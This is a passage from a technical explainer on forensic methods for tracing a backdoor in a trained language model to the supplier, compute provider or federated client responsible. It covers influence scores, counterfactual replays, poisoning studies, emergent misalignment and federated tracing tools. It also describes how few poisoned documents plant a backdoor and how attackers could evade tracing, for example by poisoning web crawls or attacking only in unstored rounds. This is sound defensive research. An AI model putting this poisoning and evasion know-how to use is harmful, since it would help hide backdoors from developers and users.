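The ranking of individual text blocks was specific to one run. When Lee and colleagues changed the batch size, the optimizer or a numerical setting but kept the same blocks, correlations between the rankings ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Rankings from different seeds agreed no better.

Suppose one document from supplier 17 has the highest score in the invented run. The score may be correct for this run, which is the one the investigator cares about. But with another seed, the same document would probably have had an unremarkable score, so its effect depended heavily on chance factors such as its place in the data order. The high score is therefore weak grounds for blaming the document's author, and even weaker grounds for assuming that the next model would be safe without the document.

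The patterns by data family did carry over. As the models began to solve the problems, worked examples and arithmetic facts appeared among the most extreme 5% of scores at 2.1 to 2.6 times the rate expected from their share of the data, while web text was rare there. Lee and colleagues then deleted one family at a time and continued training with three seeds. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with an average of 148 after a random deletion of the same size. Without arithmetic facts it solved 126, without code 139, and without verbal descriptions 144. The scores ranked the families in the same order, although worked examples had an advantage because they shared the test's format.

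A shortlist of suppliers should therefore be more reliable than a shortlist of documents, but the evidence is indirect. The four families looked very different, while two suppliers of code may send similar files. The prominent families were also about equally common among the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, and their average scores were small and changed sign from one window to the next. If supplier 17's examples dominate both extremes, the model was sensitive to them, but the scores alone don't show that they caused the backdoor.

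### Bad advice and general misalignment

The work closest to a real harmful behaviour is a September 2026 study of emergent misalignment by Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad material in one narrow area begins to give harmful answers in others. The team fine-tuned the language model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then asked it 44 unrelated questions ten times each and had another model grade the answers. About 45% of the answers were misaligned, whereas the original model gave acceptable answers more than 95% of the time.

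The researchers scored every training example, removed a fifth of them, and retrained with 12 combinations of starting weights and data order:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---:|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The 20% with the highest influence scores | about 40% |
| The 20% with the lowest influence scores | almost 55% |

WildGuard, a program that classifies harmful text, was less useful for choosing what to remove, since removing the examples it rated most harmful had no significant effect. The influence scores evidently contained information that a reader looking for harmful text would miss. Another model rated the examples for properties such as overconfidence and wrongness, but these properties explained only part of the difference.

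The fall from 45% to 40% is still small. The bad advice was largely redundant, and a model trained on 5% of it was about as misaligned as one trained on all of it. If 20 suppliers had each contributed a share, an investigator could have ranked them correctly and still found that removing the worst one's data made little difference.

Paulo and colleagues used scores based on the final model, not a derivative through the whole run. Scores from different seeds correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, far higher than in the arithmetic experiments, possibly because scores from a finished model depend more on an example's content and less on when the model saw it. The scores didn't transfer well between different models. For career advice, some correlations were even negative, so an investigator can't safely substitute a smaller or more convenient model.

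### A planted behaviour in reinforcement learning

Nautiyal's study, published in October 2026 with test software called BehaviorTrace, is more discouraging. After a short supervised warm-up, Nautiyal trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which a model writes several responses to each prompt and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. During the first 200 steps, half of the responses were eligible for a bonus if they contained "QZXBT". In a similar earlier experiment, removing the rewarded responses had reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random responses had no effect, so Nautiyal knew which responses a correct method should identify.

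The attribution methods mostly found the steps where the model learned anything at all, and among those steps none of the methods did noticeably better than chance. Over all steps, they identified the rewarded responses with a precision of about 0.4, compared with 0.09 for guessing. But ranking by gradient size alone, which uses no information about the behaviour, did as well or better in two of three runs. Gradient size helped identify rewarded responses because, in GRPO, a group of responses with equal scores doesn't change the weights, and the bonus made scores unequal.

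Nautiyal then scored responses individually. After he corrected for the probability the model assigned to each response, the results varied between runs with identical settings. In one run, the direction of the gradient separated responses with the planted word from the others with a score of 0.62, slightly better than the 0.5 expected by chance. A fresh set of responses from the same checkpoint gave 0.53, which was statistically indistinguishable from chance.

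He had to generate fresh responses because the training log held only hashes of the originals. An investigator can't compute a gradient from a hash, so the developer needs to keep the text or be able to regenerate it.

The study tested approximate methods on one planted word in a small model, so an exact derivative over a short window might still give better results. The study shows that an investigator should compare any influence score with a ranking by gradient size, and repeat the analysis before naming a provider whose machines generated the responses.

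### What cheaper methods achieve

Most cheaper methods avoid the backward pass through training and work from the finished model. The classical formula is

$$I_i \approx -\nabla\phi(\theta_T)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell_i(\theta_T),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $H$, the Hessian, describes how the total training loss curves around the final weights. The formula assumes that training has settled at a minimum, which is rarely true of a large model, and $H$ is too large to compute exactly. Quirke and colleagues compared several approximations with MAGIC by fine-tuning GPT-2 and retraining it 400 times on reduced data:

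| Method | What it uses | Agreement with retraining |
|---|---|---:|
| MAGIC | Every training state, regenerated by replay | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints, with the steps between them approximated | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final model and an approximate Hessian | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final model and compressed gradients | 0.18 |

These methods save the most time when an investigator has many behaviours to study, because much of the work can be reused. For a single behaviour, they can take longer than the exact method. Ilyas and Engstrom describe EK-FAC as 20 to 100 times slower for one test image on the image classifier.

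A method with weak agreement on random removals can still be useful. EK-FAC was one of the two methods that changed the misalignment rate in the bad-advice experiments. Kowal and colleagues had similar success with directions in the activations. They fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad examples, and filtering by their Concept Influence scores changed the models' rated "evilness" more than filtering by ordinary influence scores. A much simpler method measures how strongly each training example activates the direction. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples instead of about 20 minutes, and in many tests it did about as well as ordinary influence scores.

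Different kinds of method often produce different shortlists. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods on seven language models and five tasks. Methods based on gradients, internal activations and shared wording generally agreed little with one another about which examples mattered. If one method ranks supplier 17 first and another ranks it fortieth, the investigator has reason to replay the run without that supplier's data, but not yet to accuse the supplier.

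## Testing a suspect by replaying the run without its contribution

A counterfactual replay can test an influence score's prediction. Suppose supplier 17 is on the shortlist. The investigator has to remove its examples from 4,000 microbatches and decide what to put in their place.

### Blanking, dropping and repacking

A batch might contain four examples whose gradients for one weight are 1, 2, 3 and 6, which average 3, with the last example coming from supplier 17. If the investigator blanks the slot by putting in a dummy example and multiplying its loss by zero, a program that still divides by four gets 1.5. If the investigator drops the row, a program that divides by the three remaining examples gets 2, and each counts for a third of the step instead of a quarter. If the investigator repacks the data, the result depends on which example fills the gap, and every later batch has different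 contents.

Abdullah X blanks the slots of removed examples and adds up the losses instead of averaging them, so removing one example doesn't change how much the others count. When every slot in a step is blank, AdamW's running averages would still move the weights, but his program skips the update. Applying it would be just as legitimate but would produce a different model.

To check that blanking is repeatable, he did a reference run with the slots blank, then deleted the examples from the stored data and replayed the run without them. The two runs matched in every weight and optimizer value. He got this result for four deletions from a 160-million-parameter model's data, for a random 5% of a 2.8-billion-parameter model's data, and for 400 of the 4,000 examples in the Llama fine-tuning run. All the runs used one GPU. The reference and the replay followed the same rule and shared much of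 their code, so the match doesn't show that blanking is the right definition of removal.

On the smallest model, he also tried dropping and repacking, and measured the straight-line distance between the resulting weights and those from blanking:

| Examples removed | Share of steps replayed | Distance after dropping | Distance after repacking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20, early in the run | 100% | 3.19 | 3.24 |
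| 203, in the middle | 80.3% | 1.72 | 2.60 |
| 203, late in the run | 40.8% | 0.33 | 1.95 |
| 1,013, at random | 100% | 3.24 | 3.19 |

An investigator can't tell from these distances which method is better, or whether the models behave differently. But the distances for dropping are surprisingly large. Since the program sums the losses, dropping a row should leave the other examples' gradients unchanged except for rounding, which can differ when the batch changes shape. If rounding is the explanation, the rounding differences from removing only 20 examples eventually moved the weights about as far as repacking did.

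"The model without supplier 17" can therefore refer to more than one model. Blanking seems the best choice for tracing a behaviour in the recorded run, because the other suppliers' examples keep their places and random seeds. Repacking is closer to what the developer would have done if supplier 17 had never taken part, although the developer might have bought other data instead. Neither method is suitable for testing a compute provider. Blanking provider 3's microbatches would remove innocent suppliers' examples, so the investigator should recompute the provider's gradients correctly, as described earlier.

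### How much of the run to repeat

The replay can start from the last checkpoint before the first removed example. If $m$ removed examples lie at random positions, they divide the run into $m+1$ stretches of equal expected length, and the investigator can skip only the stretch before the first example. The expected share of the run to replay is therefore about

$$\frac{m}{m+1}.$$

If a supplier's examples are placed at random, the replay covers on average 50% of the run for one example, 95.2% for 20 and 99.5% for 203. Supplier 17's examples are in 4,000 microbatches, so the first is expected about five steps into the 20,000-step run. The only checkpoint that early is the starting state, so the whole run must be replayed. Abdullah X also found little saving in practice. Replaying the 2.8-billion-parameter run without a random 5% of its data took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original.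 The saving is substantial only for data that entered late, such as a supplier's contribution to the final fine-tuning.

Testing all 64 suppliers one at a time would thus take about 64 full training runs. Halving the group of suspects with each replay takes only six runs, because $2^6 = 64$. The investigator first replays the run without 32 of the suppliers. If the backdoor disappears, the culprit is among those 32, and the next replay leaves out 16 of them. If the backdoor remains, the next replay leaves out 16 of the others.

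Halving works only if exactly one supplier is responsible. Suppose suppliers 17 and 23 each sent enough poisoned examples to create the backdoor. A random split puts them in different halves 51% of the time, and removing either half then leaves the backdoor in place. The investigator would conclude that the culprit was in the half still in use, restore the other half, and probably end up naming an innocent supplier. Removing only that supplier would reveal the mistake, because the backdoor would remain.

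The early rounds are also hard to interpret, because the first one removes half of the training data. A model trained on half as much code may write insecure code less often only because it is worse at writing code of any kind. Mistakes also add up over the rounds. If each round is correct 95% of the time, all six are correct only 74% of the time. It is usually safer to shorten the list with influence scores and then remove the remaining suspects one at a time.

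### Why exact replay does not remove chance

Exact replay ensures that any difference after removing supplier 17's examples is due to the removal. But the difference may have little to do with what those examples taught the model, because removing even harmless data changes the weights slightly, and the rest of the run can magnify that change.

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) divides the measured behaviour of a model into two parts. If $S$ is the training data and $\xi$ stands for the random choices in the run, such as the starting weights and data order, then

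$$f(S, \xi) = F(S) + \varepsilon(S, \xi),$$

where $F(S)$ is the average over many runs on the same data and $\varepsilon$ is the luck of this run. If $S'$ is the data without supplier 17, the replay measures

$$f(S,\xi) - f(S',\xi) = \big[F(S) - F(S')\big] + \big[\varepsilon(S,\xi) - \varepsilon(S',\xi)\big].$$

Exact replay keeps $\xi$ the same in both runs. The last bracket still doesn't vanish, because luck depends on the data as well.

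Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how strongly training magnifies small changes. They trained an image classifier to a chosen point, copied it, altered the copy slightly, and finished training both with the same data order and random numbers. They then calculated the loss at points on the straight line between the two final sets of weights. If the loss rises between them, the two runs have reached different solutions. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a rise. Reordering the neurons of one network to match the other did not remove it, so the networks probably weren't the same solution with the neurons in a different order.

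The same small changes had much less effect when the researchers made them 0.5% of the way through training, and after the halfway point only very large changes mattered. Fine-tuning was generally more stable than training from scratch, but this depended on the task, and some language models became less stable after longer pretraining. Replaying a run without a supplier's examples is therefore least conclusive when those examples appear from the first step.

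Even a rounding difference can change the trained model. Sun, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Surprising Instabilities in Training Deep Networks and a Theoretical Analysis*, fixed every random seed and changed only the last binary digit of the weight updates. The accuracy of their image classifier varied with a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points, almost the same as the 0.17 points from using different batches.

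Those variations in overall accuracy are small, but a narrower behaviour can vary much more, as when Xu and colleagues saw a 20-point gap on altered images. An investigator can't assume that the rate of insecure code is as stable as a benchmark score.

Researchers who study the effect of removing single examples usually average over many runs for this reason. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test with 50 random seeds. For each seed, the researchers trained GPT-2 once on all the data and 50 times with one example missing, keeping the starting weights and data order the same, for a total of 2,550 runs. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), removing different examples from a small network's data produced results that looked nearly alike, and a reliable signal appeared only after averaging over many seeds. Removing all of a supplier's data should have a larger effect, but the investigator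 still needs to know how large a difference chance alone would produce.

### Removing random data as a control

A control replay removes randomly chosen data, in the same amount as the suspect supplied. Suppose the rate of insecure code on trigger prompts falls from 90% to 60% without supplier 17's data. If random removals give rates between 55% and 92%, the fall is only weak evidence against supplier 17. If they all give rates between 88% and 92%, supplier 17's examples contributed more to the behaviour than randomly chosen examples did.

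With $k$ controls, the investigator can calculate a p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls with at least as large a fall}}{k+1}.$$

If removing supplier 17's data were no different from removing random data, it would have one chance in $k+1$ of producing the largest fall, where $k$ is the number of controls. The smallest possible p-value is therefore $1/(k+1)$, so a test of a single suspect needs at least 19 controls to reach the usual 5% level.

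Testing more suspects gives luck more opportunities. A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of suspects $n$, which means that the investigator needs

$$k \ge 20n - 1.$$

Testing all 64 suppliers requires 1,279 controls, and testing three requires 59. Suspects who supplied similar amounts can share the controls, so with one additional replay per suspect, the totals are 1,343 and 62 replays.

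The lower figure is valid only if the shortlist came from evidence, such as the wording of the examples, that doesn't depend on the run's randomness. MAGIC scores do depend on it, because they predict what a removal would do in this particular run. Even if all 64 suppliers were harmless, removing the three with the highest scores would probably cause larger falls than most random removals. An investigator who chose suspects by these scores should either correct for all 64 suppliers or repeat the whole test with a new seed.

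Controls should also match the suspect's data in kind and timing. If supplier 17 sent only Python code, removing random web pages is a poor comparison, because losing any large set of Python files might change how the model writes code. If the supplier's examples appeared from the first step, the controls' examples should too, because early changes to a run grow more than later ones.

A rank-based p-value ignores the size of the fall. When the rate is 88% to 92% in five controls and 1% without supplier 17, the p-value is 1/6, but most people would rightly find the result convincing. A statistical model of the controls could take the size into account, but the investigator would need reason to think that the backdoor doesn't occasionally fail to appear by chance, and five controls aren't enough to rule that out.

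Sixty-two full runs may be affordable for a model with one billion parameters, but not for a very large one. The investigator could shorten the replays by starting them all from a later checkpoint. This would also reduce the effect of chance, if the results of Kwok and colleagues carry over, but it would test only the data used after that checkpoint.

### How few documents a backdoor needs

The amount of data a supplier provided is a poor guide to whether that supplier could be responsible for the harmful behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mixing in 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The number of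 poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training text, which was only 0.00016% for the largest model with 250 documents.

The smallest of the 64 suppliers could therefore have created the backdoor. The result also makes random controls more useful, because deleting a random sample the size of an average supplier's share would remove only about four of the 250 poisoned documents and leave the backdoor almost unchanged.

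Gibberish is easy to measure and may be easier to plant than insecure code. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data weakened another backdoor, which made the model switch languages. Later work suggests that a backdoor can survive such training but may be weak. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned models' early training data, then used clean data to train the models as software agents. Some effect remained even at the lowest dose tested. However, they made only one run at each of the low doses, and the effect didn't rise steadily with the amount of poison. They attribute this unevenness to chance. An investigator tracing such a weak behaviour to its source would need many controls.

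### Two suppliers behind one backdoor

Suppose that the invented model needs 200 poisoned documents to learn the backdoor. Removing suppliers one at a time then gives very different results depending on how the documents are divided:

| Poisoned documents | Rate without supplier 17 | Rate without supplier 23 | Rate without both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 250 from supplier 17 only | 1% | 90% | 1% |
| 250 from each | 90% | 90% | 1% |
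| 125 from each | 1% | 1% | 1% |

When each supplier sent 250, either set was enough to produce the behaviour, so removing one set at a time would clear both suppliers. The behaviour needed both sets when each supplier sent 125, so the same test would make each supplier look as responsible as one that had acted alone.

Someone other than the suppliers could have written the documents. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that an outsider could get enough text into public web crawls by posting comments on web pages. If two honest suppliers collected the same pages, both would deliver that text, and removing only one supplier's data would leave the backdoor in place.

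Harmless data can be necessary as well. If supplier 40 provided nearly all the Python code, a model trained without it might write hardly any Python, secure or insecure, and the backdoor would seem to disappear. The investigator should therefore check that the model still writes working code on ordinary prompts.

Removing every pair of suppliers would take 2,016 replays. The investigator would need far fewer by first removing every example that contains the trigger phrase, whoever sent it. If the backdoor disappears, the investigator can restore one supplier's share at a time. A supplier whose examples bring the backdoor back was sufficient on its own. If the backdoor returns only when several suppliers' shares are restored together, none of them was sufficient alone. This approach can miss poisoned text that doesn't use the exact phrase, so if the backdoor survives the first removal, the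 investigator can't rule out any supplier.

### Sharing responsibility with Shapley values

Shapley values, from game theory, offer a more general way to divide responsibility. *Data Shapley* (2019) applies them to training data. Imagine that the suppliers join the run one at a time in a random order. A supplier's Shapley value is the average change in the behaviour when it joins. If $v(S)$ is the rate of insecure code after training on the data of a set $S$ of suppliers, and $N$ is the full set of $n$ suppliers, then the value of supplier $i$ is

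$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

When suppliers 17 and 23 have each sent 250 poisoned documents, whichever is added to the run first raises the rate from 1% to 90%, and the other adds nothing. Each comes before the other in half of the possible orders, so each has an average contribution of 44.5 percentage points. Removing one supplier at a time gives both a value of zero. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) illustrates this error with two copyright owners whose works are nearly identical.

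When each sent 125, whichever joins second raises the rate, so each again has a Shapley value of 44.5 points. Single removal gives each the full 89. *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* (2025) describes the same pattern in data markets, where, compared with Shapley values, payments based on single removal are too high for sources that complement each other and too low for sources that resemble each other.

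Shapley values correct both errors, but they are the same in two cases that an investigator would want to tell apart, one in which Supplier 17 could have created the backdoor alone and one in which it could not. The rates in the table above are more informative than the average.

Shapley values also shrink as more suppliers send similar data, which *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) demonstrates with clusters of similar data points. If 20 suppliers each sent enough poison to cause the behaviour, each would have a value of about 4.5 points and look nearly harmless. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) objects that someone who copies a dataset receives half of its value. In an investigation, a reseller that copied a poisoner's files could halve the poisoner's apparent responsibility.

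The cost is a bigger obstacle. As Liu (2020), in *Absolute Shapley Value*, points out, an exact calculation may require a model for every possible subset of the data sources. For 64 suppliers, that is $2^{64}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ training runs. Sampling random orders is cheaper. According to *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022), an estimate for one source is within $\epsilon$ of the true value, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of orders is at least

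$$\frac{r^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2},$$

where $r$ is the range of the changes that the source can cause. If adding a supplier never lowers the rate of insecure code, $r$ is at most 1. An error of up to 10 percentage points with 95% confidence then takes 185 orders. Each order needs two models for one supplier, one without its data and one with it, or 370 in all. Estimating all 64 values would take about 11,700. Many of those models would train on only a few suppliers' data and might not write usable code at all, so their behaviour would reveal little about the released model.

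With three suspects, the investigator can keep the other 61 suppliers in every run and try all eight combinations of including or excluding the suspects. The original run is one of the eight, which leaves seven replays, plus controls. The results would show directly which suspects were sufficient for the harmful behaviour, which were necessary and which made no difference.

### When the model generates its own training data

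Removal is more complicated in reinforcement learning, because the model writes the responses it later learns from. Suppose the developer also trains the invented model this way, and early on provider 3 returns a response with insecure code, which the scoring program wrongly rewards. The model begins to write more such code, and the log soon contains thousands of similar responses. If the investigator removes only the first response and replays the rest of the log, the later responses can still teach the model the same habit. The first response will then look harmless, even though the later ones might not exist without it.

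Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes between replaying the recorded later data and letting the changed model collect new data. The expected effects of a small change are related by

$$\text{effect with new data} = \text{average effect in replay} + \sum_c \dot{Q}(c)\,F(c),$$

where $c$ is a possible continuation of the run, $\dot{Q}(c)$ is how quickly its probability changes as the first response loses weight, and $F(c)$ is the behaviour of the model that results from it. With a fixed dataset the last term is zero. In reinforcement learning it can be large enough to reverse the answer. Rege proves that in a game with two choices and only two rounds, removal can appear to help in one kind of test and to do harm in the other.

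Replaying more of the recorded data can't fill this gap. Rege also proves that two training environments can give the same result for every possible replay and still differ in the data a changed model would have gone on to collect. An exception is when the model affects later data only through its own choices and the investigator knows how likely each choice was before and after the change. The investigator can then reweight recorded runs by the ratio of those probabilities. For a language model, though, the ratio would be a product over thousands of tokens and could become extremely large or small, and the developer usually has only one recorded run to reweight.

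The difference is sometimes small. Rege shows that it shrinks with the square of the learning rate when the learning rate is low enough and the model never comes close to ruling out any choice. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared influence scores with and without the effect on later data for two simulated robots. Both kinds of score had similarly low agreement with retraining, at 0.192 and 0.191 for one robot and 0.218 with both for the other. The test covered only two rounds of training, and Liu and colleagues caution that the result "need not hold universally". In another experiment, they found training samples that seemed harmful after one round but turned out to be useful over several.

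An investigator who suspects a particular response should therefore replay the run without it both with the later data fixed and with the model generating new responses. The second test needs the original prompts and random seeds, but the new responses will still soon differ from the recorded ones, so it also needs control runs that remove other responses instead. If the backdoor disappears only when the model generates new responses, the suspect response mattered through the later data it led to. If it disappears only when the later data stay fixed, the model would probably have learned the behaviour from other responses anyway.

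## Federated training, where clients' data and updates are private

In federated training, the server can replay only its own part of the run. Suppose the 64 suppliers in the invented case refuse to hand over their data and become federated clients instead. In each of 200 rounds, every client returns an update, the change it made to the weights. If $\Delta_i^t$ is client $i$'s update in round $t$ and $p_i$ is its share of the training data, the server computes

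$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_i p_i\,\Delta_i^t.$$

To replay this sum exactly, the server needs the updates, the clients' shares, the list of clients that took part and the order of addition. If some updates arrive late, it also needs the model version each client started from, as in other asynchronous training. A match shows that the server combined the updates as agreed, but not how client 17 produced its updates, because the replay takes them as inputs.

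The server also can't work out what would have happened without client 17. It can leave that client's updates out of the sum, but the other clients would then have started later rounds from a different model and sent different updates. Take a model with one weight, which starts at 0, and two clients with equal shares. Client A's data favour a weight of 0 and client B's favour 4. In each round, a client's update is half the distance from the current weight to the value its data favour:

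| Round | Weight at the start | A's update | B's update | Weight at the end |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the server drops client B and adds up client A's recorded updates, the weight ends at −0.5, but it would have stayed at 0 if A had trained alone. This is because A's second update corrected a change that B had caused, and the replay applies the correction without the change. For a true counterfactual replay, client A would have to train again on data that only it has.

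### FedDebug

FedDebug, a 2023 tool by Gill and colleagues, saves each client's model as it reaches the server, along with the round number, the settings and metrics such as response time and training loss. When a developer sets a breakpoint, FedDebug opens a simulation on the server while the real training continues. The developer can step forwards or backwards one round at a time, or step into a round and watch the global model change as the server adds each client's model. If nothing looks wrong, the simulation runs through the recorded rounds until it catches up with the live training.

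FedDebug can also search for a faulty client without any test data. It generates random images and keeps up to ten on which at least five clients' models agree about the label, choosing images that bring together different groups of clients. For each image, it lists the neurons whose values exceed 0.003 in each client's model. If $A_i$ is the list for client $i$, the suspect is

$$\hat c = \arg\max_c \left|\bigcap_{i \neq c} A_i\right|.$$

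FedDebug leaves out each client in turn and counts the neurons that are active in all the remaining clients' models. The suspect is the client whose absence gives the highest count. For example, suppose neurons 5, 6 and 7 are active in the models of clients 1 and 2, and neurons 7 and 8 are active in client 3's model. The count is three without client 3 but only one without client 1 or client 2, so client 3 is the suspect.

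This calculation produces a suspect even if every client is honest, so the developer needs some other reason to think a client is at fault.

Gill and colleagues tested FedDebug in 68 configurations. One client was faulty in 36 of them, and FedDebug identified it every time. Those 36 covered three image classifiers, two datasets, two ways of dividing the data, and 10, 30 or 50 clients. In the other 32, between two and seven clients were faulty, and average accuracy was 90.3%. Accuracy was much lower, at 50% to 80%, for one classifier, ResNet-50, with 50 clients. Recording made the server's aggregation about 48% slower, but aggregation is so quick that this added only 1.2% to a round's training time.

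All the faults were wrong labels, and in the main tests every label in a faulty client's data was wrong. When only 40% of the labels were wrong, accuracy fell to about 58% for one classifier and 87.5% for another. A backdoor would probably be harder to find, because random images don't contain the trigger and a backdoored model might activate the same neurons as the other models on all of them.

After finding a suspect client, the developer can remove it from the round where the fault began. FedDebug recomputes that round's model from the other clients' stored models and restarts training from there. The result is exactly the model that round would have produced without the client, but later rounds are new training, and Gill and colleagues acknowledge that clients may no longer have their old data. So if the fault disappears, the developer can't be sure that removing the client was the reason.

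### FLForensics

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, start from a harmful output discovered after release. Their method, FLForensics, stores the global model and the clients' updates from some of the rounds. Suppose the model gives input $x$ the attacker's chosen label $y$. If $\Omega$ is the set of stored rounds and $\alpha_t$ the learning rate, client $i$'s score is

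$$s_i = -\sum_{t \in \Omega} \alpha_t\, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t)^{\top} \Delta_i^t,$$

counting only the rounds in which the client took part. This is a simple influence score, with a client's update in the place of a training example. The score is positive if the client's updates tended to make the harmful answer more likely.

An honest client can also have a high score. If $y$ is "cat" and a client has mostly cat pictures, its updates make the model more likely to label any picture a cat. FLForensics therefore computes a second score, $s'_i$, with the same label but an unrelated input, which can be random noise. With invented numbers, three groups of clients might look like this:

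| Clients | $s_i$ | $s'_i$ | $s'_i / s_i$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Honest, with many cats | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Honest, with few cats | −2 | −3 | Not needed |

The HDBSCAN algorithm clusters clients with similar pairs of scores, without requiring the number of clusters in advance. FLForensics keeps the clusters with a positive average $s_i$ and computes the ratio of the second score to the first, both for each cluster and for all of them together. It classifies a cluster as malicious if its ratio is no higher than the overall one. If the groups here are the same size, the overall ratio is 9/18, or 0.5, so FLForensics classifies only the first group as malicious.

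Some cluster always falls at or below the overall ratio, so an ordinary mistake by the model could lead to an accusation. Jia and colleagues suggest first checking whether the two scores differ much in any suspicious cluster. This check correctly classified 48 of 50 inputs from real attacks and 49 of 50 ordinary mistakes.

FLForensics was tested on four image datasets and one of tweets, with three kinds of attack. It classified 95% to 100% of clients correctly, and made no mistakes in 11 of the 15 combinations of dataset and attack. With only the first score, accuracy was usually around 90%. Storing one round in ten took 3 to 22 GB. When malicious clients had only a 20% chance of attacking in each round, FLForensics missed 35% of them, but the backdoor then worked only 20% of the time.

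At least 10% of the clients were malicious in these tests, because weaker attacks usually failed. The tests therefore don't cover a single malicious client among 64. They also don't appear to include a client that knew which rounds the server stored and attacked only in the others. The server could guard against this by choosing at random which rounds to store and keeping the choice secret.

In one case, Jia and colleagues also retrained without the clients that FLForensics had identified. The attack's success rate fell from 17.4% to 5.6%, while ordinary accuracy rose slightly. This drop is better evidence than the scores that the identified clients were responsible, although FLForensics had missed a tenth of the malicious clients in that case.

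*FLTracer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares each client with its own past as well as with other clients. It uses a Kalman filter, a method for predicting the next state of a changing system, and treats a sudden departure from the prediction as a sign of attack. It can also indicate when an attack began and which part of the model was altered. Comparing clients with their own past helps when honest clients have very different data. On such data, FLTracer caught 96.88% of malicious clients on average, with a false positive rate of 2.67%. At that rate, one check of 63 honest clients would flag one or two. An honest client whose data suddenly changed would be especially at risk of being flagged.

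### Tracing the output of a language model

FedDebug and FLForensics were built for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. *TraceFL* (2023) finds the neurons in the global model that mattered for a particular prediction, then measures how much each client contributed to them. In tests that included language models, it identified the responsible client with 99% accuracy on average, compared with 32% for an earlier technique.

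Gill, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *ProToken*, trace generated text one token at a time. Because the global weights are a weighted average of the clients' weights, a neuron's output before its activation function is also a weighted average. If $h$ is the neuron's input, then

$$\theta_{\text{global}}^{\top} h = \sum_i p_i\,(\theta_i^{\top} h).$$

For several late layers, ProToken substitutes each client's weights and records the output $h_i^{\ell}$, while keeping the input from the global model. It then uses the gradient $g^{\ell}$ of the token's score to give more weight to the outputs that mattered for that token. A client's total for a response is

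$$P_i = \sum_{\text{tokens}} \sum_{\ell} \langle h_i^{\ell}, g^{\ell} \rangle.$$

The researchers trained two of six clients to produce a fixed refusal after a trigger phrase. Across four models and four subjects, ProToken gave one of those two the highest total 98.62% of the time on average, compared with 33% for picking a client at random. With 55 clients, 25 of them malicious, accuracy stayed above 92%, compared with 45% for a random pick. The models had 270 million to one billion parameters, and the largest was the same size as the model in the invented case. The main experiment used only five test inputs per configuration.

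ProToken examines the clients' models from a single round. If a client planted a backdoor early and then left, it would have no model in the last round to examine, and every remaining client would have started that round from a backdoored model.

### When the server sees only sums

FedDebug, FLForensics and ProToken all need each client's model or update. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) notes that forensic methods for federated learning typically assume that someone stored the gradients. With secure aggregation, the server never has individual clients' updates. It can still replay the run exactly from each round's summed update, which would take 0.8 TB of storage for all 200 rounds, compared with 51 TB for every client's updates. But it can trace the behaviour no further than the group of clients that took part in a round.

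If different clients take part in different rounds, a record of who took part in each round helps the developer trace the behaviour to a client. Suppose 16 of the 64 clients train in each round, and the developer tests the saved global models on trigger prompts. The rate of insecure code jumps in three rounds, and client 17 took part in all of them. Even if client 17 caused the jumps, the developer should expect about one other client to have taken part in all three by chance. With five jumps, the expected number of such clients falls to about 0.05.

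In *FedGT* (2023), the server deliberately assigns clients to overlapping groups, uses secure aggregation within each group, tests each group's combined model for signs of an attack, and works out which clients could explain the results. For example, the developer could number the clients from 0 to 63 in binary and make two groups for each of the six digits, one for clients with a 0 in that position and one for clients with a 1. If only one client is malicious, one group in each pair fails the test, and those six groups give the digits of the client's number.

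Two malicious clients can defeat this simple design. Clients 17 (010001) and 23 (010111) would make both groups fail for two of the digits, and clients 19 and 21 would produce the same result, so the server could not tell which pair was responsible. The server would also have to detect one client's backdoor in a sum of 32 updates.

Zhang, Guo and Huang (2026), in *FedAttr*, estimate a client's update by subtracting sums. The server asks for $M$ sums that include client $i$ and $N$ randomly chosen others, and $M$ sums of $N$ clients that leave $i$ out:

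$$\hat\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} S(U_m) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} S(V_m).$$

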